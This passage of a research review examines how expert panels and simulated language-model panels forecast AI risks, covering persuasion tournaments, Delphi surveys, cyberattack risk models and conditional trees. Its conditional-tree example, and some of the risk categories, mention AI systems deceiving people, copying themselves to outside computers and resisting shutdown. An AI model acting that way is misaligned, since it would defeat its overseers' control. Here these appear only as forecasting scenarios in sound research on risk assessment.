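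The two groups agree less about the next thousand years than their similar totals suggest, because the same total can contain very different outcomes. The concerned group put the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the skeptics put it at 0.02%. The skeptics' median was higher, at 4% against 2%, for the chance that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large fall in well-being. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also the least reliable in the study, and many participants stressed their uncertainty. Still, the result suggests that a panel reporting only the chance of extinction by 2100 will leave out some common ground. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

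### The first results

By mid-2025, the outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, where the same topic at different dates counts as separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

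| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters had predicted that AI would first reach Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had predicted 2030. AI systems reached that level in 2025.

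The experts had given each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The outcomes are far from independent, since all four reflect AI systems, above all language models, improving faster than people expected. The evidence therefore favours the experts' view of AI by closer to a single one of these ratios, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying all four would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

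The experts expected faster progress in their own fields than the superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth in the AI examples but further from it in the climate technology ones. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by more than the superforecasters did.

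Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst of the tournament's groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, a larger gain than any difference between the tournament's groups. This comparison doesn't show whether the debate helped, which would require comparing the medians from before and after it.

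The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so trusting the more accurate forecasters would not have settled the argument over AI catastrophe. The test is weak, since 38 questions on several subjects give only a rough measure of skill, and most of them have little to do with AI. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, as will nearly all of the cruxes from the second study.

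### Why the gap survived

Fatigue probably explains some of the lack of movement in the tournament's forecasts. About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Participants recalled that they had been working for months by the time superforecasters met experts, and that the organisers no longer required them to post on the forum. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one participant who saw comments and messages fall off as the tournament went on, and another who had spent so long among people worried about AI that he was unprepared to explain his view to anyone else.

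But fatigue can't explain the second study, in which people were paid for their time, spoke face to face and still ended far apart. Misunderstanding also seems unlikely to be the main cause. When the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, skeptics and concerned participants gave similar lists for both sides. Some participants still complained that the other group had misread them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is. But the evidence is good enough to rule out the idea that a few more hours of explanation would have closed the gap.

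These participants got little new evidence from each other about what AI would do, perhaps because both sides already knew the main arguments. A panel of ordinary AI researchers might hear arguments that are new to them and change their forecasts more, in either direction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

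Different starting points are a stronger explanation. Many skeptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of doom have mostly failed, while concerned participants began from the fate of other species after a more intelligent one arrived. One concerned participant noticed that the two groups were doing opposite calculations. A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their chances, so five steps at 30% each give a 0.2% chance of extinction. A concerned participant lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive, so five conditions at 90% each give a 59% chance of survival and a 41% chance of catastrophe. Both calculations are valid for the steps they assume, but the groups disagree about which outcome needs a special chain of events.

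People with such different priors can accept the same argument and remain far apart. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned participant at 25% both see evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If both update correctly, the skeptic moves to 0.2% and the concerned participant to 40%, so the gap in percentage points grows. Moving the skeptic to 25% would take evidence more than 300 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and probably no single argument on the forum was that strong.

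Mistrust keeps people from treating each other's estimates as evidence. Even perfect reasoners agree only if they trust each other's reasoning, and the participants' answers about changes of mind show that these groups had little such trust. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants who would follow their peers would do so because a change of mind among people they respect would mean that something surprising had happened. They grant that deference to the group is another possible reason, and their data can't separate the two.

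Group identity may have made the mistrust worse. In the tournament, people spent one stage with others of their own type before they met the other side, which favours group polarization. In the second study, participants entered the debate as members of a "skeptic" or "concerned" camp. Neither study included a comparison with groups that were mixed from the start, so the size of this effect is unknown.

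Karger and colleagues suggest a further cause. People are freer to look for evidence that confirms their views when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger will arrive only with systems much more capable than those of 2022. Testing the explanation would require long-range forecasts that somebody can eventually score.

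None of these explanations shows whether reasons had any effect that numbers alone would not have had. Neither study had a group that saw only the other side's estimates, or a group that answered again without any contact, so the changes they recorded mix the effects of arguments, numbers, news and further reflection.

The results count against strong conformity to the whole panel, which would have brought the participants' estimates together. In the second study, the midpoint between the two starting medians was about 12.5%. A skeptic who moved only 30% of the way towards it would have ended near 4%, but the median skeptic ended at 0.12%. The results don't rule out conformity within each camp, which could help keep the camps apart because a skeptic who adopted the other side's estimate would be leaving her own group.

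The reasons may have been useful even though the gap lasted. Good arguments on both sides may have cancelled out, and the debate showed more exactly than the first estimates where the groups disagreed. Both groups learnt that they expected powerful AI this century but differed over how soon it would escape human control, whether it would have a motive to kill people, and whose judgment to trust.

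## What do current elicitations on AI exchange, and what can their results show?

The debates of 2022 and 2023 took weeks or months and left the two sides far apart. Three later elicitations on AI followed more standard procedures. One was a three-round Delphi, another used the IDEA protocol, and the third used language models in place of experts. In all three, panel members received numbers and reasons together, so the results can't show what the reasons added. The records still contain some evidence about how panel members used the reasons.

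### 272 experts on 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, such as false information, job losses and AI-enabled weapons. The experts qualified through two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Each rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that people can't interpret.

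For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad she expected the harm to be by September 2030. She did this once assuming governments and companies would add no new precautions ("business as usual") and once assuming they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable intangible damage, such as a global loss of privacy.

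The table gives the panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks it rated most severe. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons. The intervals show how much the mean might vary with another sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the experts were about the harm.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Business as usual | 95% interval | With precautions |
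|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

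The organisers ran the three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, they sent out histograms of the ratings, the experts' anonymised comments, and summaries of the comments. The paper's sample page covers the risk of AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Its summary, written by a language model, describes the split between experts who feared a rapid catastrophe and experts who found the risk implausible with current systems. In the experiments by Graeber and colleagues, retellings lost most of the information about how reliable a forecast was. The Delphi panel was better protected against this loss because members could open the original comments below the summary.

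However, the sample page lists only 12 comments explaining the estimates, for a risk on which 125 people claimed expertise, so most of the estimates in a histogram probably had no visible explanation. An expert who wondered why some colleagues had put 40% on catastrophe might find no reasons, and would then be in much the same position as someone who had received only numbers.

Some members certainly read the comments, because they replied to them. One dismissed the view that bias comes from developers' choices as "a mere hand-waving argument". Another noticed that, for systems that work worse for some groups of people, some colleagues seemed to be counting all the deaths linked to the system, and others only those beyond what would have happened without it. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, so that they miss out on transplants. In a histogram,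 this confusion would look like a difference of opinion about the size of the risk.

The paper reports the experts' final ratings but not how far they had moved since the first round. The organisers have published the data, but any measure of movement will have to allow for the questionnaire's design. In later rounds, experts found their earlier answers already filled in, so changing an answer took effort and keeping it took none. An unchanged answer could therefore reflect conviction or haste, and the study probably understates both how much people learnt and how much they were inclined to conform. Another 58 experts left before the end. Severity estimates may also have gone through only one exchange, since the paper labels its sample feedback on severity "Round 3" and its sample feedback on vulnerability "Rounds 2 and 3".

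The panel also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. The organisers declared a consensus on these ratings if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) They set no such test for severity, because the usual thresholds don't suit probability distributions. This was sensible, since a forecast doesn't need consensus, but the reported means can hide disagreement. A mean of 21.5% might come from 120 similar answers, or from 22% of the panel answering 80% and everybody else answering 5%. Saeri and colleagues do report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They suggest that an adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that a Delphi can't, but the 2023 attempt at one gives little reason to expect this.

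The panel's forecasts can be scored in a rough way after September 2030. Every risk had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, and precautions lowered the expected severity of them all. The 24 probabilities under business as usual should therefore add up to at least

18 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 210%.

The panel thus expected at least two of the 24 risks to reach the catastrophic level within five years. This sum holds whether or not the risks are independent. If none does, that will be only weak evidence against the panel's forecast, because the risks overlap and so may tend to materialise together or not at all, and because governments may take precautions that the forecast assumed they would not take. Someone would also have to decide whether AI had caused a particular $100 billion loss.

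The 10% line matters because people may act on it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers' public summary, notes that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level and warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it. They also call the panel's figures broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a range wide enough to include both 2% and 20%. They acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than others, and that specialists may be particularly worried about the risks they study.

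### Fifty questions about one cyberattack

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, tried to connect its experts' estimates to something measurable. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates

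expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of an attacker's chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and spreading through it. The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the factors for one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on small companies.

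The experts began with figures for a world in which attackers got no useful help from AI, for example ten groups of attackers each making 200 attempts a year. They then considered a hypothetical AI system that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They estimated figures such as how many groups would attack, and how often, if a given task was the hardest the system could solve. With ten factors and five tasks for each, an expert made 50 estimates per round. Each estimate included the IDEA protocol's best guess and two bounds, plus the expert's confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. One round therefore required 200 numbers and the reasons for them. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues estimate that the work for one model takes up to a month part-time.

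Between the rounds, the experts met online, where superforecasters led the discussion and questioned their reasons. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) later used this panel as a benchmark for language models. (Tobias Lorenz is not the Lorenz of the Zürich experiment, and Mario Fritz is also an author of the SaferAI study.) It reports that the panel's final medians for an AI system that could solve the hardest task were 30 groups and 400 attempts each. Together these imply a rise from 2,000 attempts a year to about 12,000, although multiplying medians gives only a rough result.

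The spread of the experts' estimates fell by about a quarter between the rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55 on Lorenz and Fritz's measure. Learning and conformity would both narrow the spread, and the study had no group that estimated twice without the workshop. The experts' written reasons don't help to separate the two. Lorenz and Fritz used a language model to label the kinds of argument in 1,862 rationales from people and simulated experts. Fewer than 1% of the human rationales mentioned the panel's average or the feedback, although the estimates had moved towards the average, so the experts may have conformed without saying so.

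An earlier SaferAI study suggests that the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Two panels of experts estimated the chance that attackers with AI would succeed in developing a piece of malware, given a 25% chance without AI. Both followed the same two-round procedure, but their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The spread of answers within one panel would not have shown this difference.

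Nobody knows the true values of these factors, so Murray and colleagues looked for another sign of good judgment. For each expert, they measured the correlation between how far estimates were from the panel's mean and how wide their ranges were. They reasoned that an expert who disagrees with everybody else should be less certain. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80. They point out that this test assumes everyone has equal access to information. But specialists are useful on a panel partly because they know different things. An expert who correctly relies on a fact that nobody else knows should be both far from the mean and confident, and she would score worse on this test as a result.

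Other mistakes were more obvious. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure for attackers without it. Another gave the same estimate for all the benchmark tasks on one factor, as if the AI system's ability made no difference. Mistakes like these are easy to make in a 50-item questionnaire, and a facilitator has little time to ask about each one.

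SaferAI also tested whether an expert would accept false figures. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report sending one cybersecurity reviewer 12 probabilities for the world without AI, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons. He objected to all three. In the 1975 experiment, several of the transport students moved towards a false mean when they saw no reasons for it. The reviewer had the advantages of knowing the field and having an argument to examine. But he was only one person, and he was checking a document alone rather than disagreeing with a group of colleagues who seemed to believe the figures.

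Murray and colleagues propose checking the models against trials that compare attackers with and without AI, and against data from security companies. One model predicts that once AI systems can solve every task in one of the benchmarks, ransomware attacks will increase by an amount these companies should be able to detect. However, AI systems would keep improving while researchers waited for the data, making it hard to attribute the increase to a particular level of ability. The models also leave out the possibility that defenders may use AI. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

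### Language models on the panel

Because assessing one attack took so much work, SaferAI did not convene human panels for the other eight. Instead, it had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The researchers used only one round because, in early tests, a second did not significantly change the quality of the model's estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi procedure. A language model simulates five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who each give an estimate, a range and a rationale. A mediator model then summarises the spread and the main arguments for higher and lower figures, without recommending a value, and the simulated experts revise their estimates. Replacing the nine people in the ransomware study with five simulated experts based on GPT-5.1 cost about $11.

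To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used benchmarks of how well AI systems perform cybersecurity tasks. They hid one published score and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the other scores and from descriptions of the systems. The two most advanced models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the remaining systems' average score. The panel's ranges were less reliable and contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

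The researchers then removed the names and descriptions of the systems and benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and true scores fell from over 0.9 to below zero. The panel's accuracy therefore depended on knowledge about the systems, not just on patterns in the numbers. But this test and the accuracy test used only one round, so they can't show whether exchange helps. The researchers removed evidence but not rationales, and no experiment in the paper compares simulated experts who saw each other's reasons with others who saw only numbers. That comparison would be cheap to run, since a panel costs $11.

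### One dissenter who moved and one who did not

One question in the ransomware study accidentally comes close to such a comparison. The worksheet gave the share of victims who pay a ransom, 30%, and the average payment among those who do, $550,000. Participants then had to estimate the average ransom, but the wording didn't make clear whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human experts answered for victims who pay, and the median of their first estimates was $550,000. In each of the two simulated panels, four of the five members multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, while the fifth started from about $550,000.

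In the panel based on Claude Opus 4.1, the mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. The member at $575,000 moved to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and should moderate its estimate. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the member in the same position kept its estimate, explaining correctly that the others were probably mixing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

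The written reasons may account for the difference. A GPT-5.1 rationale spelled out the multiplication, so the mediator could pass it on. The Opus members made the same calculation in their private reasoning, but their written rationales mentioned only modest increases from an unstated starting point. The dissenter in that panel could see that its estimate was far from the others but not why. This compares two simulated dissenters based on different models, so it is little more than an anecdote, but it suggests that a rationale helps someone who is right to hold firm only if it includes the assumption behind the number. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to specify which average they wanted, all ten simulated experts began within 6% of $550,000.

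The characters on a simulated panel also vary less than their job titles suggest. On the ransomware questions, different characters based on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by only 0.5 after the exchange. The same character based on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Agreement among five characters based on one model is therefore weak evidence, like agreement among the three experts who had all read the same paper. For this reason, Lorenz and Fritz regard the first-round spread and disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

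Agreement with human experts is also a weak test of a simulated panel. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average within 5 points of one human panel's, much closer than the two human panels were to each other. But the other human panel could have been more accurate.

### Do forecasts respond more to news than to debate?

Organisers can also avoid exchange altogether, as Katja Grace and colleagues did in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Each researcher answered alone and only once. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

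The same survey shows a drawback of asking experts only once. A differently worded question, about when machines would be able to take over every occupation, produced a date of 2116. The two dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks. A panel that discussed its answers would probably have noticed the contradiction.

The 13-year shift is large, even though the survey's organisers showed respondents nothing from their peers. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the two surveys. By contrast, the eight-week debate on AI risk barely moved the skeptics' median and lowered the concerned group's by only five points, and some of that drop came from news about policy. News about AI therefore seems to change forecasts more than arguments do.

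These studies can't prove it, however. The surveys asked when AI would reach a capability milestone, while the debaters estimated the probability of a catastrophe. A new model is direct evidence about when a milestone will arrive, but a skeptic and a concerned participant can draw opposite conclusions from it about catastrophe. The second survey also covered researchers from more conferences and journals than the first, so some of the shift may come from who answered. And because AI researchers read each other's public predictions and talk to colleagues about new models, some of the shift that looks like a response to evidence may have been conformity.

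Forecasts that move further don't necessarily become more accurate. Both groups in the persuasion tournament had underestimated progress in AI, which is some evidence that forecasters of AI capabilities needed to move towards earlier dates. But that can't show whether 2047 is a more accurate date than 2060.

Lorenz and Fritz ran a more controlled test of new evidence, on a different subject. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues had published estimates by 22 experts of how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to a simulated panel twice, adding measurements made after 2018 the second time. The medians were between 11% and 28% lower in the second run. Nothing else changed, so the new measurements probably explain most of the difference, apart from some random variation between runs.

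The researchers do not say how large the change should have been. The measurements covered only two to five years and differed from the earlier trend by at most 0.2 millimetres per ice sheet, yet they lowered the panel's median for 2300 under strong warming from 1,178 millimetres to 941. A careful expert might agree that recent years had been less alarming than expected but doubt that they justified such a large change to a forecast three centuries ahead. The model may have given too much weight to whatever appeared in its instructions.

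SaferAI's questionnaire asks experts in advance what they would conclude from each possible benchmark result. When a new AI system solves a harder task, the organisers can look up the corresponding estimate without reconvening the panel. This works only if people can predict their own reactions, and participants in the 2023 debate predicted theirs poorly.

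## How should an elicitation on AI risk be designed?

No experiment has settled which procedure an organiser should use, but the evidence supports some steps much better than others. The table gives a procedure for a panel of about a dozen experts, or for several such panels working separately.

| Step | What the organiser does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Private first estimates | Collects a best estimate, two bounds and written reasons from each expert before anyone sees a colleague's answer | Strong: averaging separate estimates gave much of the gain in most studies that measured it |
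| 2. Check of the question | Finds out how each expert read the question, and rewords it if the readings differ | Moderate: several panels caught serious misreadings, but no study had a control group |
| 3. Exchange of reasons | Shows the reasons without names | Moderate for the accuracy of individuals, weak for that of the panel's average |
| 4. Private second estimates | Asks everyone to answer again alone | Moderate: structured procedures tend to beat open meetings, by small margins |
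| 5. Publication | Publishes the estimates from both rounds | Needs no experiment, because it only adds information |

The first step, collecting estimates before the exchange, limits the damage that later steps can do. If the exchange pulls the panel towards a mistake, readers can still compare the estimates from before and after it.

Readers also need to know who left between the rounds. Suppose eight experts put a risk at 2% and four put it at 20%, so the mean is 8%. If two of those four drop out and nobody changes an estimate, the mean falls to 5.6%. An organiser can avoid mistaking dropout for a change of opinion by comparing the two rounds only for the people who completed both.

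*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) asks Delphi organisers to report how they chose their experts, how many dropped out, which statistic they used and their rule for stopping. They should set that rule in advance, because an organiser who continues until the estimates agree can always report agreement. The guide also says that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". That is fair for a probability of extinction, but forecasts of events in the next two years can support a stronger claim once the outcomes are known.

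### Do all the experts answer the same question?

Experts can disagree because they hold different views or because they interpret a question differently, and an average of their answers doesn't show which. In the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", because a figure such as a share of national income might have anchored the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

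Another of their questions, which asked the panel to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems, failed because none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covered harm to AI systems. Experts read the question in different ways, and the organisers left the answers out of their main figures. A trial run with five or six people would probably have caught this.

Definitions also matter when readers compare panels. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required about 800 million deaths. The tournament's estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, while the Delphi panel put most of its risks above 10%. Someone who saw only the word "catastrophe" would think the two groups disagreed far more than they may have.

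An organiser can test a question by asking the experts to classify borderline cases before they make estimates. If the milestone is "AI can do a software engineer's job", the organiser could ask whether a system counts if a person has to describe each task to it, if it costs more than the engineer, or if no company uses it. If the experts disagree, the definition needs more work.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe how a team at the Forecasting Research Institute wrote its questions. The writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for ways it could resolve as "yes" if the feared event had not happened, or as "no" if it had. They replaced "AI systems take away people's freedoms" with a list of thresholds for 2030, including one that AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.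 Such thresholds can look arbitrary, but they mean that experts who disagree are judging the same event.

### Milestones

When experts forecast capability milestones, the clear purpose of exchanging reasons is to share facts. One panel member may know of a test result that the others have missed, or point out that a high benchmark score came from a system allowed unlimited attempts. The organiser can ask for a source with each reason, so that the others can check the reason instead of judging how persuasive it sounds.

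The organiser should ask for probabilities at fixed dates rather than a single arrival year. An expert might give a milestone a 20% chance by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2031. The first forecast can be scored after little more than a year, whereas an answer of "2029" would leave her waiting for the event. With a few dozen such questions, she can compare the panel's average forecasts before and after the exchange and learn whether it helped. The milestones should come from different areas, because a single surprise about language models can settle several similar questions.

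In the forecasting tournament, teams' advantage over people who saw only numbers was largest once events were under way and there was news to share. This suggests reopening milestone questions every few months, even if the panel then has less time for each exchange. The evidence is indirect because nobody has compared frequent, shorter exchanges with fewer, longer ones on questions about AI.

### Catastrophes and conditional trees

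A panel can't wait until 2100 to check its forecast of extinction by that year, but it can say which earlier events would change the forecast and by how much. A conditional tree arranges these events by date, with a probability on every branch.

Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system copies itself to outside computers and resists attempts to shut it down. She then gives the chance that an AI accident kills more than a million people by 2050 as 10% if the first event has happened and 2% if it has not. Finally, she estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 for each of the four combinations of these events happening or not.

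| Self-copying by 2030 | Deadly accident by 2050 | Chance of this path | Chance of extinction on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |
| Yes | No | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
| No | Yes | 1.6% | 10% | 0.16% |
| No | No | 78.4% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

The contributions add up to 1%. If she had said 5% when asked directly, either that answer or one of the branches would have to be wrong, and she could look for the mistake. The tree also commits her to raising her estimate to 3.8% in 2030 if the first event has happened and lowering it to 0.3% if it has not. A histogram would not distinguish her from a colleague who also says 1% but thinks that neither event would make any difference.

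McCaslin and colleagues measure how useful an event is by the share of a person's uncertainty that its outcome would settle, on average:

share settled = [*p* × D(*a*, *u*) + (1 − *p*) × D(*b*, *u*)] ÷ H(*u*)

Here *u* is the current estimate of extinction, *p* is the chance of the event, and *a* and *b* are the estimates if the event does and does not happen. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(*a*, *u*) = *a* ln(*a* ÷ *u*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *u*)). H(*u*) = −*u* ln *u* − (1 − *u*) ln(1 − *u*) is the uncertainty she starts with. For the first event in the example, the share is about 13%. An event scores well if it is reasonably likely and would move the estimate a long way.

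To find such events, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named warning signs they judged at least 10% likely at successive dates, and could win $1,000 if their interview produced one of the most informative questions. They still tended to propose dramatic and improbable events. The question writers turned the interviews into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters rated them, spending about a minute on each. The superforecasters later spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 shortlisted questions.

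Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 would settle nine times as much of the superforecasters' uncertainty as popular AI questions on public forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The best question, whether an AI accident would kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response, would settle 6.3%. Some averages depend heavily on one person, though. The question about lost freedoms averaged 3.6% across eight superforecasters, but one of them, who would have raised an estimate from 0.1% to 10%, scored 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The scores also rest on people's predictions of how they would react, and participants in the 2023 debate on AI risk predicted their reactions poorly.

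Experts who were worried about AI and superforecasters found different questions useful. One question was whether by 2070 there would still be no AI system that was both highly capable and, by several tests, reliably aligned with human aims. The answer would settle 15% of the experts' uncertainty but 0.4% of the superforecasters'. An organiser should draw a separate tree for each group, because a tree built from averages would describe neither.

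Seven of the superforecasters also considered every combination of four warning signs. If experts judged that extinction-level pathogens were within easy reach and an AI accident then killed more than a million people, the group's estimate of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%. If all four warning signs appeared, it would rise to about 10%. The worried experts averaged 17% with no warning signs. The trees show that the camps would still disagree even after terrible news, which current estimates alone would not reveal.

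Two of the seven had raised their own estimates since the earlier survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the exercise or events in the intervening months caused the increases. Working through a tree may change an expert's opinion, so the direct estimate has to come before it.

Conditional estimates are hard to make. Forecasters often estimated the chance of an event and the chance of extinction if it happened, and the product of the two was larger than their overall chance of extinction. For example, someone who gives an event a 30% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if it happens, cannot consistently put the overall chance of extinction at 1%, because this path alone contributes 3%. The survey software checked for this and asked people to revise, and any organiser can copy the check with little effort.

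Each added yes-or-no event doubles the number of paths to estimate, so four events make 16. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that estimating the factors for a single kind of cyberattack takes experts weeks or months. Two or three events per tree are probably enough for a busy panel. McCaslin and colleagues also found that experts enjoyed proposing questions much more than estimating the answers, so an organiser might ask them to propose the questions and recruit practised forecasters to do most of the estimating.

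The case for trees is that they make disagreement specific and partly checkable. Murray and colleagues argue the same for splitting a risk into steps and estimating each one. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues more broadly that conditional forecasts are most useful where people can't converge on a good answer, as on very long-run questions. No study has shown that trees make an estimate for 2100 more accurate. The forecasting site Metaculus has put the extinction question and four of the indicators to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Once the 2030 events resolve, researchers can ask forecasters whether their estimates moved as they had said they would. To allow the same check, a panel's record of disagreement should include each camp's tree, its reasons and the date each near-term question resolves.

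### What to show between the rounds

An organiser who has collected experts' reasons and estimates must decide which to send back first. Under the IDEA protocol, the experts see the plotted estimates first and then discuss them. The organiser could instead send the reasons first, let everyone revise, and then show the statistics and ask again. The experts can then weigh an argument before they know how many colleagues accept it.

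The evidence for sending reasons before statistics is limited. The best support is the 1996 experiment, in which people who saw only reasons changed their forecasts more selectively than people who saw averages. No experiment has compared the two orders directly. Sending reasons first does let the organiser record separately how far the reasons and the statistics moved the panel, but the experts have to go through the questions one more time.

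Whether to tell experts the size of the majority is a harder question. A perfect reasoner would want to know that nine of twelve colleagues disagree with her, because each of the nine may have different evidence. But they may also have all read the same report, and Bolger and Wright warn that consensus can override a minority with a valid point. A sensible compromise is to give the number of separate sources behind each argument instead of the number of people on each side. If experts are shown statistics, small probabilities should be plotted on a logarithmic scale, because 0.01% and 1% look almost the same on an ordinary one.

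Reasons take time to read, and organisers worry that members of a large panel will have too many to get through. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues looked for signs of this in the experiment in which 252 members of the public read prepared answers as members of supposed panels of 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19. Afterwards, participants rated their mental load on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The median was 53, about the same as for computer work in general, and it did not rise with panel size. In every condition, more than 80% of participants rated their enjoyment above the middle of the scale.

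Interest peaked in panels of 13 and fell slightly in larger ones. In the largest panels, people found the task harder when the reasons were varied than when they repeated one argument. Belton and colleagues also suspect that people in panels of 16 or more began to skim varied reasons, because they finished faster than people in panels of 13. That evidence is shaky, because the differences in time look more like noise than a turning point. With varied reasons, people took an average of 49 minutes in panels of seven, 35 in panels of ten, 58 in panels of 13, and 50 and 47 in the two larger sizes.

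The study therefore supports showing up to about 18 short reasons per question, but it provides little evidence about longer ones. Its reasons were a sentence or two long and covered topics in the news, whereas a specialist's case for an AI forecast may fill a page. Participants were also paid for a single session, so they had little opportunity to drop out as experts do over several weeks. For panels of more than 20, Belton and colleagues suggest reducing the number of reasons while keeping as many of the arguments as possible.

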